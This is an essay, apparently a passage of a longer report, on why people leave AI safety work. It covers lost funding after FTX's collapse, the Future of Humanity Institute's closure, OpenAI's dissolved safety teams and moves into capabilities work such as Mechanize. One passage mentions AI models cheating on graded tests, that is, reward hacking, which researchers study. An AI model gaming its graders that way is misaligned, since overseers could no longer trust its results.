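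*Three Biases That Made Me Believe in AI Risk*, written by someone who once considered a career in the field, says there is a good argument that the chance of AI safety work being effective is below 10<sup>−50</sup>. No plausible stakes would justify the work at those odds. But the writer describes their defense of the number as a very rough draft, and anyone who put the chance that low would need to be almost perfectly certain about how AI will develop.

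Poor odds of success are a reason to leave only if other work looks better. MIRI's leaders accepted most of the argument so far but stayed in the field. Bourgon thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to succeed than any other plan MIRI knew of. Someone who also cares about preventing malaria, for example, might reasonably make the same comparison and leave.

Another reason people leave is that they expect someone else would do the job. *Prometheus's Shortform* describes quitting a cybersecurity job in the fall of 2022 to spend a year preparing for alignment research. ChatGPT came out two months later, and many more people entered the field. Rejection emails from safety organizations typically mentioned 400 to 700 applications for each job, and Prometheus found it hard to justify continuing when other talented people would fill those jobs anyway. If an organization's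 second choice would do the job 95% as well as its first, hiring the first choice adds only 5% of the value of that person's work.

The argument is weaker for work that nobody else is doing. In the replies, someone in AI policy said fewer than five people are seriously working on many important questions. Another reader suggested that Prometheus use their cybersecurity skills to stop people from stealing AI models, and a third suggested a normal job three or four days a week with safety work on the side. Prometheus was still torn between moving on and working on AI safety no matter what.

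### Doubting one's own part

The 2022 essay is about people who believe in the research but have come to think they aren't good enough to do it. Its author was dropping out of Stanford to work on alignment and had heard that the Bay Area rationalist community had a burnout problem, but didn't know whether it was worse than elsewhere. The author blames part of the problem on a habit of treating ability as fixed, where people hear that they are researchers of a certain quality and should do something else if they fall below a threshold. The author argues that one year of work is too little to tell how good someone will become, and that it is discouraging to belong to a community that keeps hinting you can't improve.

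Two replies describe opposite mistakes. One person had tried alignment research, judged themselves not good enough, and now had a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning. They wished they had given up earlier and thought clearer discouragement would have helped. The other person had been studying math and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months when, in 2015, a senior member of the community suggested they probably weren't smart enough for alignment. Others encouraged them to continue, and two years later the senior member admitted the mistake.

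Both accounts are credible, and together they suggest that blunt verdicts would spare some people years of misery but drive away others who would have improved. Which effect matters more depends on how accurate the verdicts are, and two anecdotes can't establish that. Another reader argued that the decision should depend on motivation, because slow progress is more likely to harm people who do the work out of obligation than people who enjoy it. Motivation seems a better guide than an early estimate of talent, because people can tell whether they enjoy the work more easily than a stranger can predict their ability.

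rmoehn (2020), in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, gives a fuller account of leaving for this reason. The full title tells other people to stay. After four years of trying to become an alignment researcher, he concluded that his results and professional relationships weren't strong enough to win more funding. He blamed gaps in his knowledge of machine learning and a habit of jumping between topics, and thought he should have spent the first two years or so on the basics. He could have gone back to part-time work and filled the gaps, but he didn't feel like it. Software development appealed to him partly because he could tell whether a program worked, whereas research always left him doubting that it was useful.

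Seven months after announcing his departure, he began coordinating applications for AI Safety Camp, a program for people trying out safety research. Someone who decides their own research isn't useful may still contribute in another role, and a count of researchers would not include that work.

Senior people have similar doubts. One grantmaker spent more than nine years at a large funder of AI safety work and became an important influence on its AI team. The grantmaker would commit to an ambitious plan, then realize after six to 18 months that it would achieve only a fraction of what they had hoped. They would spend the next two to four months blaming themselves and searching desperately until they settled on another plan. When they left, they first thought of writing in their goodbye message that they had failed for years to add anything of value. They didn't send that message, and they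 moved to another job in AI safety.

### Doubting whom the work helps

catubc (2024), in *The case for stopping AI safety research*, argues that safety researchers do AI developers "a huge economic service". On this view, current systems fail in obvious and manageable ways, and fixing those failures makes the products easier to sell while leaving problems that are harder to notice. *Changing the world for the worse* makes a related complaint, that effective altruists have paid to develop the careers of researchers who ended up advancing capabilities at leading AI companies. A reply agreed that the world would be better off if some people in AI safety stopped working on AI, but objected that the essay had run two different claims together.

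This worry applies more to some projects than others. Research that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably has obvious commercial value, while a test that could delay a product launch has much less. A researcher with this worry could therefore stay in the field by moving to less commercially useful work or to an employer that doesn't sell AI. catubc's argument that the failures are useful warnings is harder to avoid by changing jobs, because it also applies to fixes made by nonprofits.

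A farewell post by a disaffected member of the rationalist and EA communities comes closer than either of these texts to an account of someone leaving. The writer found the results of modern alignment training disturbing, believed the training might be putting AI systems in terrible psychological conditions, and thought safety arguments had encouraged a race with China. But the main complaint was about people. After attending two final community events, the writer concluded that most attendees wanted money and power, then quit every group chat and ended many friendships. A reader objected that most effective altruists don't work on AI, and that many who work directly on other causes accept low salaries.

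The post doesn't mention leaving a safety job, so it is better evidence of disaffiliation than of attrition. It also has little to do with slow research. The writer might have left even if alignment had been going well, because faster progress wouldn't have changed their opinion of the people involved.

### Is it burnout?

A disillusioned researcher and a burned-out one may both say that nothing they do makes a difference. To tell them apart, it can help to ask whether the belief persists after rest and whether the person argued for it before becoming exhausted.

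MIRI's pessimism looks like a considered belief, because its leaders gave reasons in public and held to them for years. When they gave up on the 2017 program, many of their researchers had spent much of the year living and working together in quieter, more rural places because of the pandemic. MIRI reported that this had surprisingly large benefits, with faster research and quicker feedback, so exhaustion is a poor explanation for the decision to drop the program.

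Demski is a less obvious case, because he wrote that MIRI had left him with "a somewhat burned-out feeling" about highly secretive work, but he also gave reasons for his doubts. He had never understood how a secret discovery would lead to a better future, and he thought secrecy slowed research by cutting off feedback. He still wanted to do the research and planned to make more of it public, so his doubts seem to have been about secrecy rather than the research itself.

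The grantmaker's case shows the limits of these tests. Four months of leave didn't resolve the doubts, which suggests a settled belief, but depression or harsh self-criticism can also outlast a long holiday. The same doubts came back with one project after another, so they are weak evidence about whether any particular project was worthwhile. The grantmaker's manager also worried about how the team would take the departure, which is hard to explain if the grantmaker had contributed nothing.

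Working with someone else seems to have helped the grantmaker more than rest did. In the new job, they wrote large parts of a project side by side with a coauthor, and talking usually resolved problems that would once have caused despair. The doubts returned after the project ended. Even so, a manager might help a similar employee more by finding them a collaborator than by sending them on leave.

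rmoehn's doubts are harder to classify because his funding ran out at about the same time. The writer of the farewell post felt better after leaving, with less tense shoulders and hands that no longer shook. The relief suggests that staying had been a strain, but it can't show whether the strain produced the beliefs or the beliefs produced the strain.

### When AI systems do the research

A researcher may also come to feel useless because AI systems are starting to do alignment research. Commenters on Prometheus's post disagreed about how this should affect career choices. One thought that human safety work would lose value as powerful AI approached, because people would have to develop the necessary tools beforehand. Another expected AI to make the research easier before automating it, so human work would become much more valuable before losing value. This commenter also thought that even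 automated research would need a lot of human supervision, because people wouldn't fully trust the systems doing it.

The prospect of AI helping with safety research can also be a reason to stay. Demski planned to look for ways to speed up safety research with modern AI. One supporter of his team wanted its theoretical work to be ready in case AI systems could later help finish it.

The people in the 2026 accounts complain of a shortage of time, and none of the people described here left because an AI could do their job. The grantmaker felt that no plan matched the size of the challenge and that people had only a couple more attempts left. Coxon likewise thought it was too late for anything but political action. MIRI's leaders made much the same argument in 2023, but more people may accept it now because AI progress has sped up. That progress can also make leaving harder. Prometheus feared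 that AI would eliminate the software and cybersecurity jobs that had once been the fallback.

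## Lost funding and closed organizations

Some people leave AI safety work because their job or grant has ended, even though they still believe in the work and have the energy to do it. In a forced exit, a person loses their job or grant against their wishes, then either finds other safety work or leaves the field. For example, the researchers who lost their jobs when MIRI dropped its theory team in 2024 planned to stay in the field. Whether a forced exit leads to attrition depends on how many other funders and employers there are and how long the person can go without pay.

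### Four years of work, nine months of pay

rmoehn had been trying to become an alignment researcher for four years when he announced in March 2020 that he was leaving. He started as a research student at Kagoshima University in southern Japan, running experiments on how to interrupt AI systems that learn from rewards. He spent much of that first year looking for a job or internship at an alignment organization. Afterwards he supported himself with part-time work and wrote software to win over possible employers, including Ought, a research organization that had turned him down. He gave up the part-time job around the end of 2018, and over the next year or so the alignment researcher Paul Christiano paid for nine months of his research.

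He settled on $5,000 a month, which had to cover his social insurance and some savings for periods without a grant. The nine months cost about $45,000 at that rate and made up less than a fifth of the four years. When the money ran out, he applied to two grant funds, the EA Foundation Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and both rejected him. He knew of no other promising funder and no alignment organization that would hire him to work remotely. AI Safety Camp had accepted him for its 2020 program in Toronto and chosen his research proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't afford to support himself from March to May.

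He drew a diagram of what independent alignment research requires and how those requirements are connected. In his account, funding matters most because it buys time to study, and what a researcher learns helps her get results. Conferences and summer schools let her build relationships with other researchers, but they take time and money. Funders consider both results and relationships when they decide on the next grant, so someone who loses funding also loses the means of earning more. Living in Kagoshima made it harder for him to enter this loop, because he rarely met alignment researchers by chance and, for family reasons, didn't want to move.

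Lost funding only partly forced him out, since he chose not to return to part-time work and try again later. Still, he had two applications and a place in Toronto that winter, so he doesn't seem to have been planning to leave before the money ended.

### Few funders and short grants

Short grants are risky even for researchers with good records. Suppose a funder renews 85% of its grants. A researcher on six-month grants needs five renewals in a row to work for three years without a gap, and has a 44% chance of getting them all. On one-year grants she needs only two, and her chance is 72%. If a second funder supported half of the people the first one rejected, the chance for the researcher on six-month grants would rise from 44% to 68%.

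Turning to a second funder works only if that funder judges differently and has money at the time. A large share of AI safety funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It became the most important funder of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and someone at MIRI called it by far MIRI's largest funder to date. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical research within five months, according to its *A Call for AI Safety Research*. A researcher it turns down may have few other funders to ask.

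Staff at small organizations are at greater risk of losing their jobs when funding ends. A large company that cancels a project can usually give its staff other work, but a five-person nonprofit that loses its main grant has no other jobs to offer.

Burnout surveys are a poor way to detect the effects of lost funding and closed organizations. The nine challenges in Greenberg's published results don't include losing a grant or a job, and his survey missed people who had already left. A worker whose grant is about to end might tick "anxiety", but the survey wouldn't show why they were anxious. rmoehn might not have ticked anything, because he got the 8.5 hours of sleep a night that he said he needed for research, and spent so much time on sports, Japanese and "dawdling" that he thought he should have worked more efficiently.

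### The Future Fund's unpaid grants

The FTX Future Fund used money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to pay for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By the end of June 2022, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million across all its causes. FTX collapsed that November. The fund's team resigned on November 10, according to Reynolds (2022), *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their statement that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honor many grants it had already committed.

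Grantees who had already received their money could also feel unable to spend it. When Open Philanthropy invited applications from people affected by the collapse, it included those who wanted to set their grants aside to return to FTX's creditors or depositors.

FTX's collapse also affected Open Philanthropy, the funder most of these people would naturally turn to. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a later announcement, Open Philanthropy paused its longtermist grants (those aimed at the long-term future, including AI safety) in November 2022 because of FTX's failure and a fall in Meta's share price. It resumed them with a higher bar for funding, so grantees who had lost FTX money couldn't count on Open Philanthropy to replace it.

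In the discussion under the statement by Beckstead and colleagues, someone from Lightcone, a grantee that runs LessWrong, said the organization had preferred FTX's money partly because this left other funders with more for everyone else. After the Future Fund failed, its former grantees competed for Open Philanthropy's money with people who had never depended on FTX.

Open Philanthropy replaced some grants. For example, it gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalize. A nonprofit, High Impact Professionals, offered to match job-seeking grantees with suitable employers. For individuals who had to change their plans, Open Philanthropy recommended a total of $753,162 in career transition grants. At the $5,000 a month that rmoehn lived on, that would support about 25 people for six months, or 50 for three. Open Philanthropy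 doesn't give the number of recipients or what they did next, so the total isn't a measure of how many people FTX's collapse drove out of AI safety.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) still had plenty of money when it closed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, and it became an early center for research on AI safety and governance, with about 40 staff just before the pandemic. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, writes that Open Philanthropy awarded FHI £13.3 million in 2018, and that the donation behind the grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. FHI never spent a large part of the grant because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later stopped hiring for the institute.

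Sandberg, a longtime researcher at FHI, blames the closure on friction with the faculty's rules. For example, after a funder and the university had approved one small grant, FHI's staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend it. In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. In late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024. Sandberg says his history isn't unbiased, and the faculty may have seen things differently. He also concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would come across.

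Most of the damage seems to have happened well before FHI closed. Because of the freeze, FHI lost its lead researchers and many promising junior ones, and it couldn't replace them. Its largest team, which studied AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). A count of the people who lost their jobs in April 2024 would therefore leave out everyone who left in the previous four years.

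FHI also had high turnover in good times. It hired people on two- or three-year contracts because the university made it nearly impossible to dismiss anyone, and Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. Even if everyone who was offered an extension accepted, FHI would have lost between 33% and 45% of its staff a year, compared with 11% to 18% at the leading AI companies. Sandberg defends the policy because it let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates. Some of those who left presumably wanted to stay, but others, such as those on the two-year Research Scholars Programme, knew their end date from the start.

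### OpenAI's dissolved teams

OpenAI has broken up at least three teams concerned with the long-term risks of AI. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, which had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Some of the remaining members moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

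Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, said that of about 30 people there who had worked on AGI safety (keeping AI of human level or beyond under control), only about 16 remained in August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). If his count is right, nearly half had left in about eight months. At the 18% annual turnover that SignalFire's data imply for OpenAI as a whole, only about four would have left in that time.

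Kokotajlo was a critic counting from outside the company, but Goldman names 11 people who had left, including Kokotajlo, so most of the 14 departures can be checked. The total of 30 is harder to check. If a broader definition had put 60 people in the group, 14 departures would be 23%, still well above normal. Kokotajlo's count is better evidence of an unusual wave of departures than the press reports of early 2026, which didn't include the number of safety staff who had left.

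Few of the 2024 departures were strictly forced. Kokotajlo quit a month before Superalignment ended, and its leaders resigned before OpenAI dissolved it, so their exits helped cause the closure. Kokotajlo described the other departures as "people sort of individually giving up". He suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and unprepared for it. He also thought the company had become less willing to let staff publish research on risks. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate about the risks.

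Rosie Campbell's departure from OpenAI was closer to a forced exit. OpenAI didn't dismiss her, but she left after it dissolved its AGI Readiness team in 2024, when the job she had joined to do had ended.

The third team, Mission Alignment, was meant to promote the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI created it in September 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its seven employees moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". He left OpenAI less than six months later. 莊's Chinese-language news report *OpenAI再失一名元老* quotes him as saying he had no particular reason for leaving, but had been thinking about it for a long time and the moment felt right.

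OpenAI reorganized again in July 2026, merging its safety teams with its research division. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, left that month. The merger could bring safety staff closer to the people who build the models or make them less independent of those people, and the loss of their old department doesn't show which.

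### Tracing the people who left

Finding out how many people forced out of their jobs also leave the field requires tracking them by name. This is possible for a group of 15 people who left OpenAI between 2024 and 2026: Goldman's 11 leavers, Campbell, Achiam, the safety researcher Steven Adler and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. A person counts as having stayed in the field if a later report describes them doing safety research or policy work. Plans to do such work count separately.

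| Person | What is known after OpenAI | Still in AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Moved to Anthropic, where he led a team in late 2025 | Apparently |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Criticized OpenAI's opposition to a California AI safety bill in 2024 | Yes, in August 2024 |
| Steven Adler | Independent research in 2025 | Yes |
| Miles Brundage | Co-founded a nonprofit that presses AI companies to meet high safety standards | Yes |
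| Rosie Campbell | Planned a break, then safety or policy work | Intended to be |
| Joshua Achiam | Said he could work on safe AGI from outside a leading AI company | Intended to be |
| The other nine | Not traced | Unknown |

Four of the 15 count as having stayed in the field, and two more said they intended to or could. The share who stayed could be anywhere from 27%, if all the others left, to 100%, if none did. The result for Brundage comes from 莊, who also names Adler as a co-founder of the nonprofit. Adler's role needs checking, since he was introduced elsewhere as an independent researcher.

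The method is itself biased, because journalists are more likely to follow a former OpenAI researcher who criticizes the company or starts a nonprofit than one who goes to work for a bank. The nine people who weren't traced may therefore be more likely to have left the field than the six whose plans are known. Checking this would require looking up each person and recording when the information was last correct. Kokotajlo's entry, for example, shows only what he was doing four months after he quit.

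Former staff of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) are harder to trace in this way. The institute's closing statement says that its alumni will continue their research at Oxford and elsewhere, and that AI companies, government agencies and nonprofits now study its topics. However, continued work on those topics doesn't show how many of FHI's researchers stayed in the field. Sandberg's farewell history names several who founded organizations or programs, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who became founding director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Allan Dafoe, who had set up the governance program that became GovAI. A farewell history is likely to mention successful founders, so they can't be taken as representative of the rest of the staff. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* adds that Bostrom would leave Oxford, but this doesn't establish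 what his next job would be.

A fair count should start with FHI's staff in October 2019, when its offices were fullest. The hiring freeze hadn't yet begun, so the count would include the people who later left because of it. It should exclude or separately track visitors and people who worked on other subjects, such as pandemics or extraterrestrial life, since they were never in AI safety.

### Whether closures spread talent or scatter it

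One view is that closures do little lasting harm because good people move to stronger organizations. FHI's history partly supports this. Sandberg writes that GovAI has been very successful since it left Oxford, and that FHI's former junior researchers "have gone on to great things". He also warns that institutes can outlive their purpose and use up resources others need, and says that FHI at least avoided this. Leike's career fits this view too. He was working on technical AI safety at FHI in 2016, co-led Superalignment at OpenAI in 2023, and then moved to Anthropic. In late 2025 Andrea Vallone, who had worked at OpenAI on how ChatGPT should respond to people in emotional distress, joined his team there.

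The opposing view is that a team has knowledge its members don't have individually. Sandberg quotes an FHI member who doubted that anyone could rebuild the institute by copying its structure, because it had depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. The same member thought some of that culture had spread to other groups. Sandberg believes FHI could have achieved far more if it had continued.

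Headcounts can't settle this disagreement because they don't measure whether colleagues still work together. When OpenAI moved Mission Alignment's seven employees to other teams, all of them stayed at the company at first. But if each went to a different team, none of the 21 possible pairs of collaborators stayed together. If one person had quit and the other six had moved together, 15 pairs would have remained. Retention would be higher in the first case, although the second might preserve more of what the team had learned.

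GovAI is the best example here of a team that moved together. It left FHI as a working group three years before the institute closed, while many of the other researchers left one by one during the freeze. If GovAI's success is typical, a funder who sees an organization failing should try to move whole teams early rather than wait to rehire individuals. One success isn't much evidence, though, and GovAI may have done well because interest in AI policy was growing fast.

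Another point of disagreement is whether the money remains available. When FTX failed, the money for future grants disappeared, so even a grantee who found another funder probably took money that someone else would have received. Posts are similarly scarce in a field where hundreds of people apply for each job. If a closure eliminates 40 posts and all 40 people fill existing vacancies elsewhere, they displace 40 applicants who would otherwise have been hired. Tracking only the original staff would miss this loss, because all of them stayed in the field.

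FHI's closure was different because its main funder still had money for similar work and could pay for new posts elsewhere. It is unclear whether the funder did so for FHI's former staff. Employees of OpenAI's disbanded Mission Alignment team kept their salaries, but their new jobs may no longer have been about safety.

The view that closures recycle talent therefore seems most convincing when a funder will pay a team to move together, and least convincing when the funding itself has gone. It also fits established researchers better than newcomers. Leike could choose between leading AI companies. For rmoehn, the three months in Toronto would have cost about $15,000 at his usual rate and given him the research team he had lacked in Kagoshima. A small fund for such gaps would have let him find out whether he could make a career of the work before he had to decide whether to leave.

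## Moves from safety into capabilities work

When rmoehn's money ran out, he turned to ordinary software development. Other people leave AI safety for jobs that make AI systems more capable. Some in the field think this is worse than leaving for unrelated work, because the person then adds to the danger they had been working to reduce.

Whether someone has moved from safety into capabilities work depends on the main aim of their new work. That aim is hard to judge from outside, because many safety teams are part of the companies that build the models.

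Joining a pretraining team at Anthropic is a move into capabilities work, because the team succeeds when the next model is more capable. The move is hard to classify because the company's founders wanted to make AI safer, and an employee who trains its models may believe that a catastrophe is less likely if a careful company is among the leaders. But classifying jobs by that belief would make nearly every job at Anthropic AI safety work, including sales, so it is more useful to classify them by what the team would regard as a success. A colleague who removes texts about making pathogens from the training data is still doing safety work, because she succeeds if the model becomes worse at helping with weapons.

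Alignment work that improves a product is harder to classify. A researcher who trains a chatbot to stop inventing facts makes it both safer and easier to sell. Higher sales don't disqualify this as safety work, because the definition depends on the work's aim, not its effects. For example, a safety team would still want a change that made the chatbot more honest but less popular, while a product team probably wouldn't.

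### What the counts show

Three people from MATS's first four programs selected "working/interning on AI capabilities" in its alumni survey. MATS published the job descriptions they wrote, and some fit the category much better than others.

| Job in the person's own words | Main aim under the definition |
|---|---|
| "Pretraining team at Anthropic" | Capabilities |
| "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" | Depends on which takes up more of the job |
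| "AI safety-boosting startups at Entrepreneur First's def/acc incubator" | Probably safety |

Def/acc, or defensive acceleration, is the idea of speeding up technologies that protect people. MATS noted that some safety staff at AI companies had selected both alignment and capabilities, so selecting capabilities doesn't show that someone has left safety.

MATS originally reported five such people, or 7% of respondents. It later removed two who had finished the program too late to belong in the report. Two of the remaining three had answered too late to be included in the statistics, which left one person out of 72, or 1.4%. Adding the two late answers would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that figure misleading because it still omits other alumni who answered late.

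The correction matters less than the uncertainty in the estimate. Even if the 72 respondents were a random sample, one case would be compatible with a true share of up to about 7%. People who had moved into capabilities work may also have been reluctant to tell a safety program. If one in ten of the roughly 85 alumni who didn't answer had made such a move, the share among all alumni would be about 6%.

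Christopher Clay's rough estimate covers more fellowships. He examined the profiles of 647 people and thought about 30 (4.5%) worked at frontier AI companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. That number would include lawyers and security engineers, and would exclude anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller firm. Clay also estimated that around 80% of the 647 worked in AI safety, so about 130 didn't. If he counted the 30 among those 130, fewer than one in four of the people outside the field worked at a frontier company.

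There seems to be no newer count that separates safety jobs from capabilities jobs. MATS's 2025 survey counted alumni at frontier companies, but those companies also employ safety staff.

These figures also don't measure how many people switched. A machine learning engineer who tries a fellowship and then returns to her old job would be counted, even though she never held a safety post. People also move in the other direction. One MATS alumnus left a machine learning engineering job to attend the program, and Jacob Coxon gave up training models at Anthropic with plans to join a nonprofit.

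### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. All three had been researchers at Epoch AI, a nonprofit co-founded by Besiroglu that measures and forecasts AI progress. Barnett had already left Epoch, and Fortune reported that the other two would stay for about another month.

Mechanize sells AI companies simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and a grader scores the result. The companies use the scores to train their own models through reinforcement learning, which rewards success. Most of the effort goes into making the grader fair, consistent and hard to cheat, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). Safety researchers also study how models cheat on tests, so an engineer could do much the same work for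 safety or for capabilities. Mechanize's purpose is to make models better at people's jobs, and in *You Better Mechanize* the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the company "clearly a capabilities company".

Mechanize's founders said full automation would bring enormous economic growth and abundance, and that they wanted this as soon as possible. Barnett has argued that faster AI development will lead to medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives. He thinks a violent takeover by AI systems is possible but unlikely, and that a pause in development would do little to prevent one. He wouldn't object much if AI systems gained power gradually through law and trade. Besiroglu and Erdil expected slower progress than many safety researchers do. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Besiroglu criticized the term "intelligence explosion", which usually means that AI systems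 rapidly improve themselves. He compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Mowshowitz disagrees with most of these beliefs but thought founding Mechanize made sense for people who hold them.

Some critics objected to the company's goal. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor and said this was the opposite of keeping the world safe. Others felt misled by Epoch, which had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy and had sought donations and staff on the EA Forum. *You Better Mechanize* reports that Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Epoch had clearly communicated safety priorities. The evidence for this included a statement three months earlier by Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, that he took AI risks seriously.

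Sevilla replied that Epoch's staff held a range of views and that he had become more skeptical of AI risk as he learned more. He said he had tried to be open about this and wanted Epoch's work to be useful to people whatever they believed. He stayed at Epoch. Other defenders pointed out that the Mechanize founders had publicly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for some time. A critic answered that sincere beliefs don't make an action any less harmful.

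The founders' sincerity is a good defense against the charge of betrayal, and one reader who followed the dispute had seen no convincing evidence that they broke a specific commitment. The donors may have a better complaint, since another reader noted that in early 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025 and so could have spent safety donors' money after its leaders' views had shifted. But that reader didn't know Epoch's finances and acknowledged that donors may still have received the research they paid for.

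The best-known recent move from safety to capabilities may not count as one under the strict definition, because it is doubtful that the founders' work at Epoch was AI safety work. Epoch's main aim was to find out what is happening in AI, and both people who fear the technology and people who want to speed it up use its research.

Mechanize appears to have succeeded commercially, although one reader thought at the time that the alarm was exaggerated because startups with such ambitious goals usually fail. Investors valued it at $500 million in early 2026, and in August Google was discussing a deal, reportedly worth more than $1.5 billion, to hire some of its staff and license its technology. Google had completed a deal by September, IT之家 reported in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than a dozen Mechanize engineers reportedly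 moved there too. The recruits mostly work on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and a model's final tuning. The valuation and hires don't show how much Mechanize has sped up AI progress.

### Why people move

Pay is the most obvious attraction. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) compares salaries at AI companies with those of professional athletes and writes that shares can make early employees billionaires. MATS paid $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and 30% of the alumni it surveyed said they would have taken part unpaid. But working unpaid for a few months is easier than turning down a large salary for ten years. Pay is also a better explanation for joining an AI company than for joining its capabilities team, since safety staff at the same companies can earn a lot too. One MATS alumnus who was about to join a safety team at Anthropic listed savings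 among the benefits.

Access to computing power has a similar effect. Researchers outside AI companies usually can't train the largest models or examine them in detail, which is a reason to join a company but not necessarily to work on capabilities. Someone already inside might switch teams to get more computing power, though there seems to be no evidence on how often this happens.

The shortage of safety jobs probably matters more for newcomers. In the MATS survey, 39% of alumni said job recommendations would be valuable. A researcher whose grant is ending may take a capabilities job because it is the one available, intending to return to safety work later.

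A change of belief can remove someone's reason for doing safety work and give them a reason to do capabilities work. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the belief came before the opportunity. One reader of the Mechanize dispute distinguished three possibilities, which were that the founders know their work is harmful, that they have talked themselves into thinking it isn't, or that they came to that view honestly. The founders' long record of skepticism makes the first unlikely. It doesn't rule out the second, but safety researchers could be suspected of talking themselves into their views too, since their jobs depend on AI being dangerous.

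Finally, some people hope to influence a company from within. The alumnus joining Anthropic hoped the research would inform company and government policy. That was a safety job, and it is less clear how someone working on capabilities would have the same influence.

None of these accounts mentions burnout. It could still contribute to these moves, because someone worn out by relying on short-term grants might find a steady job on a product team a relief.

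### Does the field lose twice?

The argument that moving to capabilities work is worse than an ordinary exit has three premises:

1. The person is hard to replace, so safety research loses most of what they contributed.
2. Their new work brings dangerous AI systems closer.
3. Their influence inside the company is too small to make up for this.

Someone who leaves safety for a bank causes only the first loss.

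Newcomers to safety work are often easy to replace, since hundreds of people may apply for a single job. Safety research also loses the same amount whether a person leaves for a bank or for a pretraining team, so their replaceability in safety work doesn't affect which move is worse. That depends on how easily the new employer could have found someone else. Joining the pretraining team is worse than joining the bank if *c*(1 − *q*) is greater than *i*, where *c* is the harm done by the new work, *q* is the share of that harm that a substitute would have done anyway, and *i* is the good that the person does through influence inside the company. For example, if the work does 10 units of harm and a substitute would have done nine of them, joining the pretraining team is better if the person's influence does more than one unit of good.

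Google's interest in Mechanize suggests that some people are hard to replace. Divided among 35 employees, the reported $1.5 billion would be about $43 million each, although it also covered the technology license and part of it might have gone to investors. Founders are a special case because the company might not exist without them. Funding seems easier to replace, since one investor said that Mechanize had no trouble raising money and that his stake had partly displaced another investor's.

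People who reject the second premise may doubt that the work is dangerous or think its benefits are worth the risk. A better chess program, for example, wouldn't endanger anyone. One Mechanize investor worried less about economically useful AI than about the superhuman "geniuses in a data center" that leading companies want to build. A critic replied that nobody could automate the whole economy without speeding up the race to build superhuman AI researchers. The critic has the better argument, because Mechanize began with software engineering, and better coding models can help companies build the next generation of AI.

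The disagreement about the benefits of faster AI development is more fundamental. Sevilla put the chance that AI turns out badly for humanity at 15%, yet he supported faster development, partly because a ten-year delay could greatly affect his older relatives' health. Someone who agrees with him may see speeding up AI as a gain instead of the second loss, while someone who thinks the extra years would greatly reduce the chance of extinction may consider that loss far larger than the first.

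The July 2026 open letter about pacing development could count against the third premise, since at least 1,100 AI company employees signed it, and people outside the companies couldn't have signed as employees. Coxon's experience training models probably also made his warning more newsworthy. But he had that influence by resigning, which doesn't show that he could have changed anything by staying. Shaya Zarkesh's account of Anthropic suggests that employees can instead come to accept the company's reasons for staying ahead of its competitors.

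The double loss is therefore most plausible when someone gives up a rare safety role to found or lead a capabilities project. It is much less plausible when a fellow can't find a safety post and takes an ordinary engineering job, because others could readily have done either job. More safety posts might keep that fellow in the field, but they would probably not have kept the founders of Mechanize, who wanted AI to advance faster.

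## Scandal and leaving the community

The critic who called Tamay Besiroglu a traitor over Mechanize thought Besiroglu had let down a community as well as a cause. Both the EA and rationalist communities have had scandals since 2021, which may have driven people out of AI safety.

A scandal can affect whether people trust a community's leaders, whether they call themselves members, and whether they continue doing the work. A researcher might stop trusting the people who run EA's main organizations but still go to its conferences. She disaffiliates only if she stops calling herself a member, and she can do that without leaving her job.

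### The events people cite

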